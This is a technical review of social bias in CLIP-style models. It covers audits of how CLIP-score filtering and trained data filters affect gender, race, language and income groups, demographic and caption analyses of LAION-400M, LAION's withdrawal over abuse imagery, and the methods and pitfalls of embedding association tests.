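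**Sexuality and gender identity.** The CLIP filter removed texts containing "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" much more often than texts with other identity words. CLIP's training did not target offensive language, but the pattern resembles that of a blocklist used to clean a large text collection. This is possibly because pornographic websites use several of these words in text that doesn't match the picture well. The filter removed 200 of the 211 sexually explicit texts that Hong and colleagues found in a sample. Distinguishing this explanation from a bias against the words themselves would require comparing the filter's results for ordinary pictures of gay and straight couples with equally accurate captions.

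**Gender and age.** Amazon's face-analysis software found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 images. Among these, there were 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering (59% men) and 64% more afterwards (62% men). Labelling faces by their similarity to 597 people with self-reported gender gave a slightly smaller difference in the same direction. The filter kept girls more often than boys, but men in their sixties more often than women of that age.

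**Race.** The filter removed pictures of people labelled Asian at the highest rate, followed by those labelled white, Latino and Black. Hong and colleagues emphasise "exclusion amplification", in which an already rare group loses a larger share of its data. Their results for gender and language fit this description, but those for race do not, because white people made up two thirds of the faces and lost a larger share than Latino or Black people. The race labels are also uncertain. They come from CLIP's own embeddings and were right for only 65% of Latina women in a test set.

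**Stereotypes.** For each word that appeared in at least 100 texts, Hong and colleagues compared the share of texts kept when the word appeared with a term for women and when it appeared with a term for men. Texts with "queen" or "valentines" were kept more often when they mentioned women, and texts with "technology" or "career" when they mentioned men. This matches the "boss" example, but the evidence is weaker than the word lists make it seem. The men's list also includes "Texas" and "comfortable", which have no obvious link to a stereotype. The lists contain only the words with the largest differences, and for a word found in only about 100 texts, chance alone can easily produce a difference of ten percentage points.

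**Language and region.** The filter kept 48% of the English texts, which made up 35.5% of the total. It kept 30% of all texts, so it must have kept only about 20% of the rest, which raises English from roughly a third of the data to more than half. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese came next. The filter also kept a larger share of the data from websites in Western countries, whether Hong and colleagues located them by web address or by server. The gap was smaller among English texts alone, where the filter kept a large share from some non-Western countries, so language explains part of the gap.

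Pass rates also varied by type of website. Pairs from stock-photo sites passed the filter most often, 20 points above the next category, and those from well-known American and British news sites also passed more often than average. This could explain some of the differences between groups. If one group appears more often on websites with careful alt text, even an unbiased filter would keep more of its pictures. Hong and colleagues therefore don't claim that a person's group caused the removal. A stronger test would vary only the person in the picture, or only the identity word in the caption, and measure how the score changes.

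The audit also covers only the CLIP filter. CommonPool's builders had already run toxicity detectors on the text and images, and those removals would add to the filter's. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such detectors flagged African Americans' writing as offensive more often than other people's.

### Lower scores for poorer households

Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (*Bridging the Digital Divide*, 2023) tested CLIP on Dollar Street, which has 38,479 photographs from homes in 63 countries. Each photograph is labeled with its subject, such as "toilet" or "spices", and the household's monthly income. The researchers put the subject label into a sentence like "This is a photo of a toilet" and computed the sentence's similarity to the photograph. They tested two OpenAI models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and a larger model trained on LAION data.

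| Monthly income | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| $195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| $694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| $2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

All three models give the poorest quarter the lowest scores and the two richest quarters similar scores. As an illustration, if each quarter's scores had a standard deviation of 0.04, DataComp's threshold of 0.243 for ViT-L/14 would remove about 34% of the poorest quarter's photographs and 10% of the richest quarter's.

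Nwatu and colleagues also searched the photographs by label. For a label with N photographs, they took the N highest-scoring ones and counted how many had that label. The search found 86.5% of the toilet-paper photographs from the richest quarter and 7.3% of those from the poorest. Seven of the ten countries with the worst results overall were in Africa and had low average incomes.

Some of the difference comes from the labels. In poorer homes, a photograph labelled "toilet paper" may show leaves, grass or a newspaper, so a low similarity to that label is reasonable. Someone posting the same photograph online might caption it "leaves", and CLIP might score that caption well. The study therefore shows that CLIP gives lower scores to photographs from poorer households when all households get the same English labels, but it doesn't show how often a filter would remove photographs with captions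 their owners wrote.

### Filters trained for the purpose

Developers soon began training models specifically for filtering. Fang, Jose and colleagues (*Data Filtering Networks*, 2023) started from OpenAI's CLIP weights and continued training on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified. They then fine-tuned the model on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, and used it to select the top 15% of CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs. A model trained on the resulting set, DFN-2B, was more accurate than models trained on any of the other sets below. All the figures are zero-shot ImageNet accuracy for encoders of the same size, and the Meta CLIP figure comes from Xu and colleagues.

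| Training set | Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | OpenAI's CLIP score | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | Search queries with a limit | 75.5% |
| Meta CLIP, 400 million pairs | Rebuilt queries with a limit | 76.2% |
| DataComp-1B | CLIP score and similarity to ImageNet | 79.2% |
| DFN-2B | Trained filter | 81.4% |

A more accurate model isn't necessarily a better filter. Fang and colleagues found that a model with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's could select equally useful data. The filter's performance depended on the quality of its own training data. When they replaced even a small part of a good 10-million-pair set with unfiltered web pairs, the resulting filter was only slightly better than no filtering.

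A fairly small set of examples can therefore determine which of several billion web pairs are kept. Here that set was partly private and partly drawn from COCO, which shows far more lighter-skinned than darker-skinned people. Fang and colleagues note that fine-tuning a filter makes it select data more like the fine-tuning set. If that applies to people as well as objects, the filter would keep more pictures and captions like COCO's. They tested accuracy on 38 tasks but did not measure which people were removed from the data. Such removals matter for the finished model because *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* links an encoder's bias to its training set.

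### Selecting by words alone

Meta CLIP uses no filter model and selects pairs only by their words. Xu and colleagues tested each step with a smaller encoder, always training on the same total number of examples. Unfiltered web pairs gave 54.1% accuracy on ImageNet, and English pairs gave 57.4%. Requiring a match with a query raised this to 60.8%, and adding the limit of 20,000 pairs per query raised it to 65.5%. LAION-400M, which was filtered with CLIP, reached 60.0%, so at this scale developers could get better accuracy without a CLIP score.

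Xu and colleagues argue that starting from scratch avoids the biases a filter introduces. It does avoid the biases of an existing image model, but the query list introduces others because it comes from the English Wikipedia and works only on English text. Anyone can read the list and count the matches for each query, whereas a CLIP score doesn't show why the filter dropped a pair. There seems to be no published comparison of how many pictures of each group the two methods remove from the same raw pairs.

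*CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) selected pairs by how much information the text or image carries, and found that this alone did not work better than selecting them by CLIP score. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) used a model to filter its own training data repeatedly. The paper warns that such a model tends to select examples that confirm what it has already learned, which could favour popular or dominant views over those of minorities. To counter this, it mixes other data back in.

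It also suggests filtering subgroups to different degrees. In the worked example with average scores of 0.32 and 0.28, using each group's own average as its threshold would keep half of each group. But a developer would first have to assign billions of pairs to groups, which would introduce the errors that come with perceived labels. If a group's scores are lower because its captions are worse, a lower threshold would also admit more texts that don't match their images.

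## How people appear in the training pairs

CLIP's ideal scores depend on how often each word accompanies pictures of each group, and researchers can count these pairings in a public dataset. The most thorough count covers LAION-400M, which LAION built as an open substitute for CLIP's private data. Most of BLIP's larger training set comes from LAION.

### Labelling 200 million people by machine

LAION distributes links to images, and some of them stop working every year. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy downloaded in September 2022, which had 376 million pairs, or 91% of the original. They labelled the people in it as follows:

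1. An object detector, YOLO11, drew a box around each person. They kept even its uncertain detections so as to miss few people.
2. They dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels stopped matching human ones reliably below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
3. For gender, three vision-language models labelled 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues picked 100,000 of these, nearly all with a unanimous label, and used them to train a classifier that started from SigLIP.
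4. For race, they searched the alt text for country names and ethnic terms, and took a million boxes for each of seven groups. A box became a training example only if all three models chose the group that the search word suggested. A second SigLIP classifier learned from 25,000 examples per group, plus unclear ones.
5. The two classifiers labelled all 199.9 million boxes.

The race rule required all three models' predictions to match the search word, which happened for 33.5% of the "Black" boxes but only 2.7% of the "Latino" ones. The classifier therefore probably learned from people who look most typical of their group.

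One annotator checked the detector on 200 images. The detector was fully correct on 82.5% of them, drew a box around something other than a person on 10%, and missed someone on 7.5%. The gender classifier correctly labeled 97.2% of the boxes held back from its training, and 95% and 90% of the people in two datasets with human labels.

Two people then labelled 648 images to check both classifiers. For race, Girrbach and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.638 on average between a human and the classifier, and 0.654 between the two humans. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The classifier is thus about as reliable as a second person, but two people often disagree. The two labellers disagreed most about who looks white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and who looks East Asian or Southeast Asian.

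The gender classifier and the humans never confused men with women, but the classifier sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the humans had chosen "unclear". The race classifier could make a similar mistake. It learned "Middle Eastern" partly from pictures whose captions named countries such as Iraq and Syria, and many of these are probably news photographs. If it relies on military clothing, it will label too many people in pictures of war as Middle Eastern.

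### Who is in the pictures

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, and the rest are unclear or mixed. White people are the largest racial group, at about 28% of boxes, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label, so white people make up more than half of those that do. Their true share may be higher, because the classifier marked white people as "unclear" more often than others in tests. It may do the same with Black people, since its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together across the full dataset.

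Girrbach and colleagues also ran their classifiers on Conceptual 12M, another of BLIP's sources. The mix of people was similar, with somewhat more white people and more pictures of men and women together.

Captions in LAION-400M mention rich and English-speaking countries most often. About 603,000 pictures with people have captions mentioning the United States, and 602,000 have captions mentioning India, which has about four times the population. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia appear less often than their populations would suggest.

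Girrbach and colleagues attribute CLIP's treatment of men as the default gender to the larger number of men, but the ideal score suggests that this explains only a little of it. If captions describe both genders in the same way, "man" leads "person" for men's pictures by less than "woman" leads "person" for women's, but the difference is only ln(42/35), or 0.18, compared with 1.39 for the "boss" gap. Differences in what people write about men and women could easily matter more.

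### One caption for everyone in the picture

Only 17% of the pictures with people show both men and women. This affects what CLIP learns because alt text describes a whole image, and CLIP turns each image into a single embedding. When a picture captioned "surgeon at work" shows a male surgeon alone, training links the whole caption to an image of a man. If two female nurses were also in the picture, training would link the same caption to a scene with both genders.

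Suppose 100 captions contain "surgeon", and pictures of only men outnumber pictures of only women by three to one. The table shows how pictures that show both men and women would reduce the overall difference.

| Pictures showing both genders | Pictures with a man | Pictures with a woman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 25 | 3.0 |
| 17 | 79 | 38 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 88 | 63 | 1.4 |

Pictures that show both men and women weaken gender associations, and LAION-400M has few of them. These pictures also make the associations less accurate, because training pairs a caption word about one person with everyone else in the picture too.

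### Crime words in the alt text

To measure associations with crime, Girrbach and colleagues used 63 words, including "terrorist", "thief" and "fraud". They expanded a list from Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. They found every picture whose alt text contained one of the words, set aside those with mixed or unclear groups, and compared each group's share of the remainder with its share of the whole dataset:

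change = (share of pictures with a crime word) / (share of all pictures) − 1

The result for men was +57%. For example, if men made up 55% of the pictures overall, they would make up 86% of those with a crime word. The baseline is the dataset's own mix of people, not population figures or crime statistics, so the larger number of men in the dataset does not produce this result.

The same ratio measures how much more often a group's captions contain a crime word than captions do on average. Its logarithm is therefore the pointwise mutual information, which CLIP's ideal score reflects.

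| Group | Change from baseline | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 1.12 |
| Black | +51% | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 0.18 |
| Latino | +19% | 0.17 |
| South Asian | +13% | 0.12 |
| White | −22% | −0.25 |
| East Asian | −22% | −0.25 |

The gap of 1.37 between people labelled Middle Eastern and people labelled white means that crime words are 3.9 times as common in captions for the Middle Eastern group as in captions for the white group. The white group could still be the largest in pictures with crime words, because it makes up a much larger share of the pictures overall.

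The figures count every caption with a crime word, whether the person pictured is a defendant, a judge, a victim or an actor, and the list includes "suspect", "warrant", "corruption" and the ambiguous "battery". They therefore don't measure how often captions call people criminals. But CLIP's loss doesn't make this distinction either, so a picture of a male police officer can also strengthen the link between men and crime. Of the 59 crime words that appeared in at least 100 captions, all except "felony" leaned towards men, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few odd words.

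The Middle Eastern result is less certain because pictures of war may have been labelled wrongly. Random mistakes in the race labels would instead make the groups look more alike than they are.

### Positive and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues also scored the alt text with VADER, a program that uses a list of positive and negative words to rate a text from −1 to 1. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% of those for women. The average score was 0.06 for men and 0.12 for women. Captions for people labelled Middle Eastern had the highest negative share, at 40%, and the lowest average score, at 0.03. Captions for people labelled white or Southeast Asian had the highest average scores, at about 0.11.

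A trained sentiment classifier confirmed the gender difference, but a caption that uses positive words such as "hot" or "beautiful" may still reduce a woman to her looks. When Girrbach and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector on the same captions, captions for pictures of women scored higher for hateful, targeted and aggressive text than captions for pictures of men. This is partly because the detector's training focused on hatred of women and immigrants. Many of the highest scores also came from pornographic content.

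### Topics tied to each group

To find which topics are associated with each group, Girrbach and colleagues used the descriptions that InternVL3-8B had written for each person, so the results reflect the pictures and the captioning model rather than the alt text. They turned each description into an embedding and trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break an embedding down into a few recurring features. They matched the features to 2,392 topics from two standard lists, then ranked the topics by their pointwise mutual information with each group, combining results from 24 autoencoders. The table lists some of the highest-ranked themes.

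| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Basketball, football, assault and injury | Gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
| East Asian | Comics, video games, martial arts | Comics, school and languages, pets and dolls |
| Latino | Bull and horse riding, luxury cars, soccer | Culture, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, the military | Islam, archaeology, culture |
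| South Asian | Kabaddi, cricket, Indian religions | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | Fruit and vegetables, markets, natural medicine |
| White | Men's health, ice hockey, management | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

These are the most distinctive topics for each group, not the most common ones. Some reflect where people live, such as cricket in South Asia. Others give a narrow picture of a region, such as weapons for Middle Eastern men. A few are errors of the method. "Java (programming language)" ranked first for Southeast Asian men because Java is also an island, and "curling" ranked second for Black women, probably because the captions describe curly hair.

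The topics for white people are more general, which Girrbach and colleagues take as evidence that white people are the default in the dataset. Group size is a simpler explanation for part of this. A topic can't be as distinctive of a large group as it can of a small one, because the pointwise mutual information between a group and a topic can't exceed −ln(the group's share). The limit is 1.2 for a group with 30% of the people and 3.9 for one with 2%.

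### Pornographic and hateful text

The first audit of LAION-400M, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), came out within weeks of the dataset. It reports that typing ordinary words such as "Aunty", "Nigerian" and "Latina" into LAION's search page returned pornographic pictures. The page used CLIP to rank images, so these results could come from CLIP's associations as well as from the data.

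To separate the two, they searched the alt text directly for three words. They then counted how many of the matching pairs also had one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot", in the text or the web address.

| Word in alt text | Pairs | With a sexual term | Of those, LAION's tag was "unlikely" to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 79% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 38% |
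| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 59% |

The last column suggests that LAION's automatic tag missed a lot of pornography, but the word search also has false alarms, so the true rates are uncertain. The list included "adult" and "hot", which could flag a shop's caption for an adult nun costume. These pairs are a tiny part of the 414 million, but they could still affect a model because the ideal score depends on the captions within each group.

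Birhane and colleagues also showed how a demeaning caption can pass LAION's similarity threshold of 0.3. CLIP scored a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins at 0.28 with a caption that described her as an astronaut and 0.31 with one that described her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit, so the filter would keep only the false caption. That caption also describes more of what the picture shows, so the difference in scores isn't necessarily due to gender bias.

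A later audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), measured hateful text in 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. It used pysentimiento, the same detector that Girrbach and colleagues later used. In the LAION-400M sample, 0.298% of captions scored above 0.5 for hateful, targeted or aggressive text, compared with 0.344% in the LAION-2B sample. Across the full datasets, those rates correspond to about 1.2 million and 8 million pairs.

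The increase is 15%, but Birhane and colleagues report about 12% because they cautiously compare the top of the smaller set's margin of error with the bottom of the larger set's. They attribute the increase to scale. But LAION had also lowered its CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger set, and may have drawn on worse parts of the web, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The detector also flags some political text, such as a headline about government spending on illegal immigrants that scored 0.90 for hate.

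Filtering by image removes only some of the hateful text. LAION's safety classifier looks only at the image. Of the images it rated unsafe, 6.25% had text that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of those it rated safe. Most images are in the safe group, so even that low rate amounts to millions of pairs in LAION-2B. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering by both text and image.

### LAION's withdrawal and re-release

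In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), Thiel reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material. They mostly compared hashes (digital fingerprints of images) with databases of known abuse images. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

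LAION took down its datasets, including LAION-400M, on 19 December 2023 (LAION, 2023). It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before publication. LAION could not recall copies that others had downloaded, and models already trained on the data, such as BLIP, were unchanged.

In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its dataset (LAION, 2024). It had compared its links with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations, without opening the links. It estimates that more than half of the 2,236 matching links no longer worked. LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children.

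The clean-up removed far more than the known abuse images. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million pairs with both a very high unsafe score and suspicious words in the text. A stricter version leaves out 176 million, including most of the pornography. Removing these pairs could weaken the link between women and sexual words and reduce the number of women in the data. There seems to be no published count of the people in the removed pairs.

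### What is unknown about CLIP's own data

CLIP's training pairs are private, so the share of women, the racial mix and the number of captions with crime words or slurs are unknown. OpenAI's documentation, as Birhane and colleagues quoted it in 2021, mentions crawling "a handful of websites" and using existing datasets such as the Flickr collection that also supplied SLIP's pairs. One of the dataset's creators added that the text usually combines an image's title and description. One unit in a released CLIP model responds to pornographic images, which suggests OpenAI did not filter out all of them.

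LAION-400M is only a rough guide to the pairs OpenAI used to train CLIP. Conceptual 12M gave similar results, which suggests that image collections with English alt text show much the same mix of people. But OpenAI limited the number of pairs per search query and did not rely on alt text alone, and either choice could change who appears and which words accompany them. Researchers therefore have to look for bias in the finished CLIP model.

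## Measuring bias with embedding association tests

An embedding association test (EAT) measures whether one group's embeddings lie closer than another's to a chosen set of words or images. It needs only the trained model, not the training pairs. The scores for SimCLRv2 and iGPT in the section on SLIP came from such a test.

### From reaction times to cosine similarities

The method comes from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists introduced in 1998. Participants sort words into categories as fast as they can, pressing the same key for two categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people associate the categories that share a key.

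*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between words. It used GloVe, a model that gives each word an embedding based on the words that appear near it. This version of GloVe was trained on 840 billion words of web text. The journal *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2017. The table compares effect sizes in people with those in GloVe.

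| Association | People | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men with career, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The effects have the same direction in both columns, but their sizes are not comparable, because the first column comes from experiments on people, while GloVe's results depend on how much the scores vary between words. GloVe's 1.81 therefore doesn't mean that web text is more biased than the people who took the test.

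*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) applied the same formula to whole sentences, and Steed and Caliskan applied it to pictures. Because CLIP puts texts and images in one space, tests can also mix the two, for example by comparing pictures of people with words for emotions. Researchers have used mixed tests to study religion, disability and American identity, among other subjects. *Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023) collected 250 Flickr pictures for each of 14 groups. For models that process an image and a text together, it replaced the cosine similarity with the predicted probability that the two match. The same change would work for BLIP's matching mode.

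### The formulas

Let X and Y be the embeddings of two groups, such as pictures of women and pictures of men. Let A and B be two sets of attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association score of a single embedding w is

s(w, A, B) = mean_{a∈A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b∈B} cos(w, b)

A positive score means that w is closer to A than to B on average. In the same notation, the effect size from the section on SLIP is

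d = [ mean_{x∈X} s(x, A, B) − mean_{y∈Y} s(y, A, B) ] / std_{w∈X∪Y} s(w, A, B)

To test significance, researchers pool the scores and split them into two equal groups in every possible way, or in many random ways. The p-value is the share of splits in which the difference between the two groups exceeds the observed difference.

A single-category version scores one embedding without a comparison group:

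d(w, A, B) = [ mean_{a∈A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b∈B} cos(w, b) ] / std_{x∈A∪B} cos(w, x)

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used an embedding association test to score 50 occupation words by their closeness to female and male words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States.

### A worked example

Suppose the association scores are 0.10 and 0.06 for two pictures in group X, and 0.02 and 0.00 for two in group Y. The group averages are 0.08 and 0.01, so the difference is 0.07. The sample standard deviation of all four scores is 0.0443, so d = 0.07/0.0443 ≈ 1.58.

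That is almost twice the usual threshold of 0.8 for a large effect (0.5 is medium and 0.2 small). But only six splits of four scores into two pairs exist, and chance alone would produce the most extreme one a sixth of the time. Very different sets of scores can also produce the same d:

| Scores | Group X | Group Y | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.58 |
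| Divided by ten | 0.010, 0.006 | 0.002, 0.000 | 0.007 | 1.58 |
| Lowered by 0.04 | 0.06, 0.02 | −0.02, −0.04 | 0.07 | 1.58 |

Dividing all the similarities by ten shrinks the difference and the standard deviation equally, so d stays the same, but zero-shot classification changes. If A and B each contain one text and the temperature is 0.01, a difference of 0.07 multiplies the odds of text A over text B by about 1,100, while a difference of 0.007 doubles them.

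In the last row, group X is closer to A and group Y is closer to B, but in the original scores neither group is closer to B. A positive d therefore doesn't show that Y is associated with B, only that Y's association with A, relative to B, is weaker than X's.

The choice of pictures also affects d through the denominator, the standard deviation of the scores. If captions use text B equally often for both genders, the numerator is the ideal gap of 0.014 from the "boss" example. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 because the pictures vary in clothing and setting, d is 0.28. With uniform studio portraits and a standard deviation of 0.01, d is 1.4, although the association in the captions is the same.

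An EAT's denominator includes the difference between the groups, so d can't exceed 2 however far apart the groups are. The usual thresholds are based on a denominator that measures only the spread within each group. With that denominator, d would be 3.13 in the worked example.

Reporting the average similarities beside d would avoid much of this ambiguity. For example, Janghorbani and de Melo report that CLIP's similarity between pictures representing Islam and the word "terrorist" was 0.220, compared with 0.212 for "virtuous". At a temperature of 0.01, that difference would make "terrorist" 2.2 times as probable as "virtuous".

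### Sexual objectification in nine CLIP models

In psychology, "sexual objectification" means treating a person as a body or a collection of body parts. In experiments, people attribute fewer emotions and thoughts to someone shown in a sexualised way. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses EATs to look for a similar pattern in nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-400M.

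The photographs came from a research database of ten white women, each photographed from the waist up in either a black shirt or a black bra. The women showed anger, sadness or happiness, strongly or weakly, with their hair tied back or loose. Each test used 20 photographs of clothed women and 20 of the same women partly clothed.

For anger, set A contained six phrases such as "angry person" and "angry woman", and set B contained the same phrases without "angry". Wolfe and colleagues put each phrase into five templates, such as "a photo of a …", making 30 texts per set. A positive d means adding the emotion word raises the text's similarity to images of clothed women more than to images of partly clothed women.

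A second experiment compared 20 photographs of professional women with 20 of professional men, found through image searches such as "female CEO" and "male CEO". Wolfe and colleagues excluded sexually suggestive photographs. Set A described a sexual partner, with phrases such as "person to kiss", and set B named the profession. A positive d means that the photographs of women are more closely associated with the sexual phrases, relative to the profession, than the photographs of men are.

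The table shows the results for strong expressions and for the three professions. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05. Models whose names start with "RN" use ResNets, an older design of image encoder.

| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Science | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.09* | 0.95* | 0.22 | 0.60* | 0.37 | 1.03* |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.26* | 0.51* | 0.68* | 0.11 | 0.79* | 0.76* |
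| ViT-L/14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −1.08* | −0.07 | 1.11* | 0.68* |
| RN50 | 0.70* | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.20* |
| RN101 | 1.11* | 0.96* | −0.29 | 0.65* | 0.99* | 1.20* |
| RN50x4 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.88* | 1.13* |
| RN50x16 | 1.26* | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.02* | 0.80* |
| RN50x64 | 1.06* | 0.63* | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.66* | 0.32 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/32 | 1.37* | 1.61* | 1.26* | 0.62* | 0.86* | 0.89* |

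Anger gave the most consistent result of the emotions. The LAION-400M model had the largest effect for every emotion, and for happiness its effect was well above that of OpenAI's model with the same encoder size. Happiness mostly showed no effect, and for ViT-L/14 the effect was strongly reversed. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that happy faces may be so common online that they are the default, or that "happy" may describe the viewer's pleasure instead of the woman's mood. They did not test either explanation.

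The only planned difference between the two sets of photographs was clothing, so the clothing probably caused the difference in scores. Maps of the image areas that most affect the similarity support this. On average, the maps highlighted only the face for clothed women, but both the face and chest for partly clothed women. The experiment can't show whether the effect is specific to women, because no equivalent database of men exists. Bare skin might make CLIP's embedding represent facial expression less strongly in photographs of men too.

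The professional results have another possible explanation, because d depends on how similar the images are to both the sexual phrases and the profession words. In an invented example, photographs of women and men both have an average similarity of 0.18 with the sexual phrases. Their average similarity with "CEO" and related words is 0.24 for women and 0.26 for men. The association scores are then −0.06 for women and −0.08 for men, so d is positive even though the sexual phrases fit both groups equally. A positive d could therefore come from a link between women and sex, a link between men and business, or both. Comparing the groups separately on each set of texts would distinguish these possibilities.

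### Texts and images can give opposite results

An EAT can use either texts or images for the groups, and either for the attributes, so each test has four versions. These can give different results for the same model. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) tested whether CLIP associated men with science and women with liberal arts. The text-only test found a large, statistically significant effect in the opposite direction to the stereotype. The image-only effect matched the stereotype but was small and not significant. The image-only test did find a significant association of men with career and women with family.

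Age shows a similar reversal. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* found that 131 models, on average, associated pleasantness more with older people in image-only tests and more with younger people in text-only tests. One suggested reason is that the texts represent older people by old-fashioned names, which are rare in training data. A photograph also reveals much more about a person's age than a name does.

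Another possible explanation is that CLIP's loss compares images with texts, but never two texts or two images with each other. If two texts each have a similarity of 0.3 with the same picture, their similarity with each other can be anything from −0.82 to 1. Training on many pictures narrows this range, but no term in the loss sets a target for the similarity between the two texts. Text-only and image-only scores can therefore vary with little effect on how well the model matches images with texts.

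The most relevant version of the test depends on how people use the model. Zero-shot classification and image search compare images with texts, so a mixed test fits them best. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder, so a text-only test is more relevant there. Many vision-language models use only an image encoder, which calls for an image-only test. A result from one version is weak evidence of bias in an application that calls for another.

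### Changing the words or pictures

A test represents a broad concept with a short list of examples, and different examples can change the result. Steed and Caliskan's race result for iGPT reversed with more pictures. Even the strength of a facial expression can matter. Using the same women, clothes and texts, Wolfe and colleagues found that ViT-L/14's effect for happiness was −1.08 with strong smiles and −0.43 with weaker ones, and only the first was statistically significant. For sadness, ViT-B/32's effect was larger with weak expressions (1.42) than with strong ones (0.95).

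The choice of word list has a similar effect. For one set of European American and African American names, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a d of 1.50 with one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with another. They had dropped some African American names that were too rare in GloVe's training text.

The p-value doesn't account for the choice of words. The permutation test shuffles the members of X and Y but keeps A and B fixed, so a very low p-value doesn't rule out a different result with another list of pleasant words. The p-value also doesn't show whether the examples differ in something irrelevant, such as brightness, which caused some of the "biases" that Sirotkin and colleagues found in an untrained network. Using several templates, as Wolfe and colleagues did, reduces the effect of wording but doesn't remove irrelevant differences between the examples.

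### Embeddings in a narrow cone

Some models' embeddings nearly all point in the same direction. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen embeddings is 0.997. If this compressed all association scores equally, d would not change, as in the example of dividing by ten. The shared direction becomes a problem when it affects some words more than others.

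Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct for this with a procedure called whitening:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is an embedding, μ is the average of a large sample of embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Subtracting μ removes what all the embeddings share. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) then shrinks the directions with a lot of variation and stretches those with little.

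Ono and colleagues ran ten standard tests on seven text models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests that compared European American and African American names. In one of these, GloVe's effect fell from 0.95 to 0.24. In the test that pairs musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones, GPT-2's effect went from −0.87 to 1.05, and the positive value agrees with how people respond.

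Whitening clearly improved GPT-2's embeddings, raising the correlation between its word similarities and people's ratings from 0.26 to 0.62 on one benchmark. But for two text models trained with a contrastive loss, the correlation hardly changed for single words and fell slightly for sentences. When whitening changes such a model's association test results, it is therefore harder to tell whether the results before or after whitening are right.

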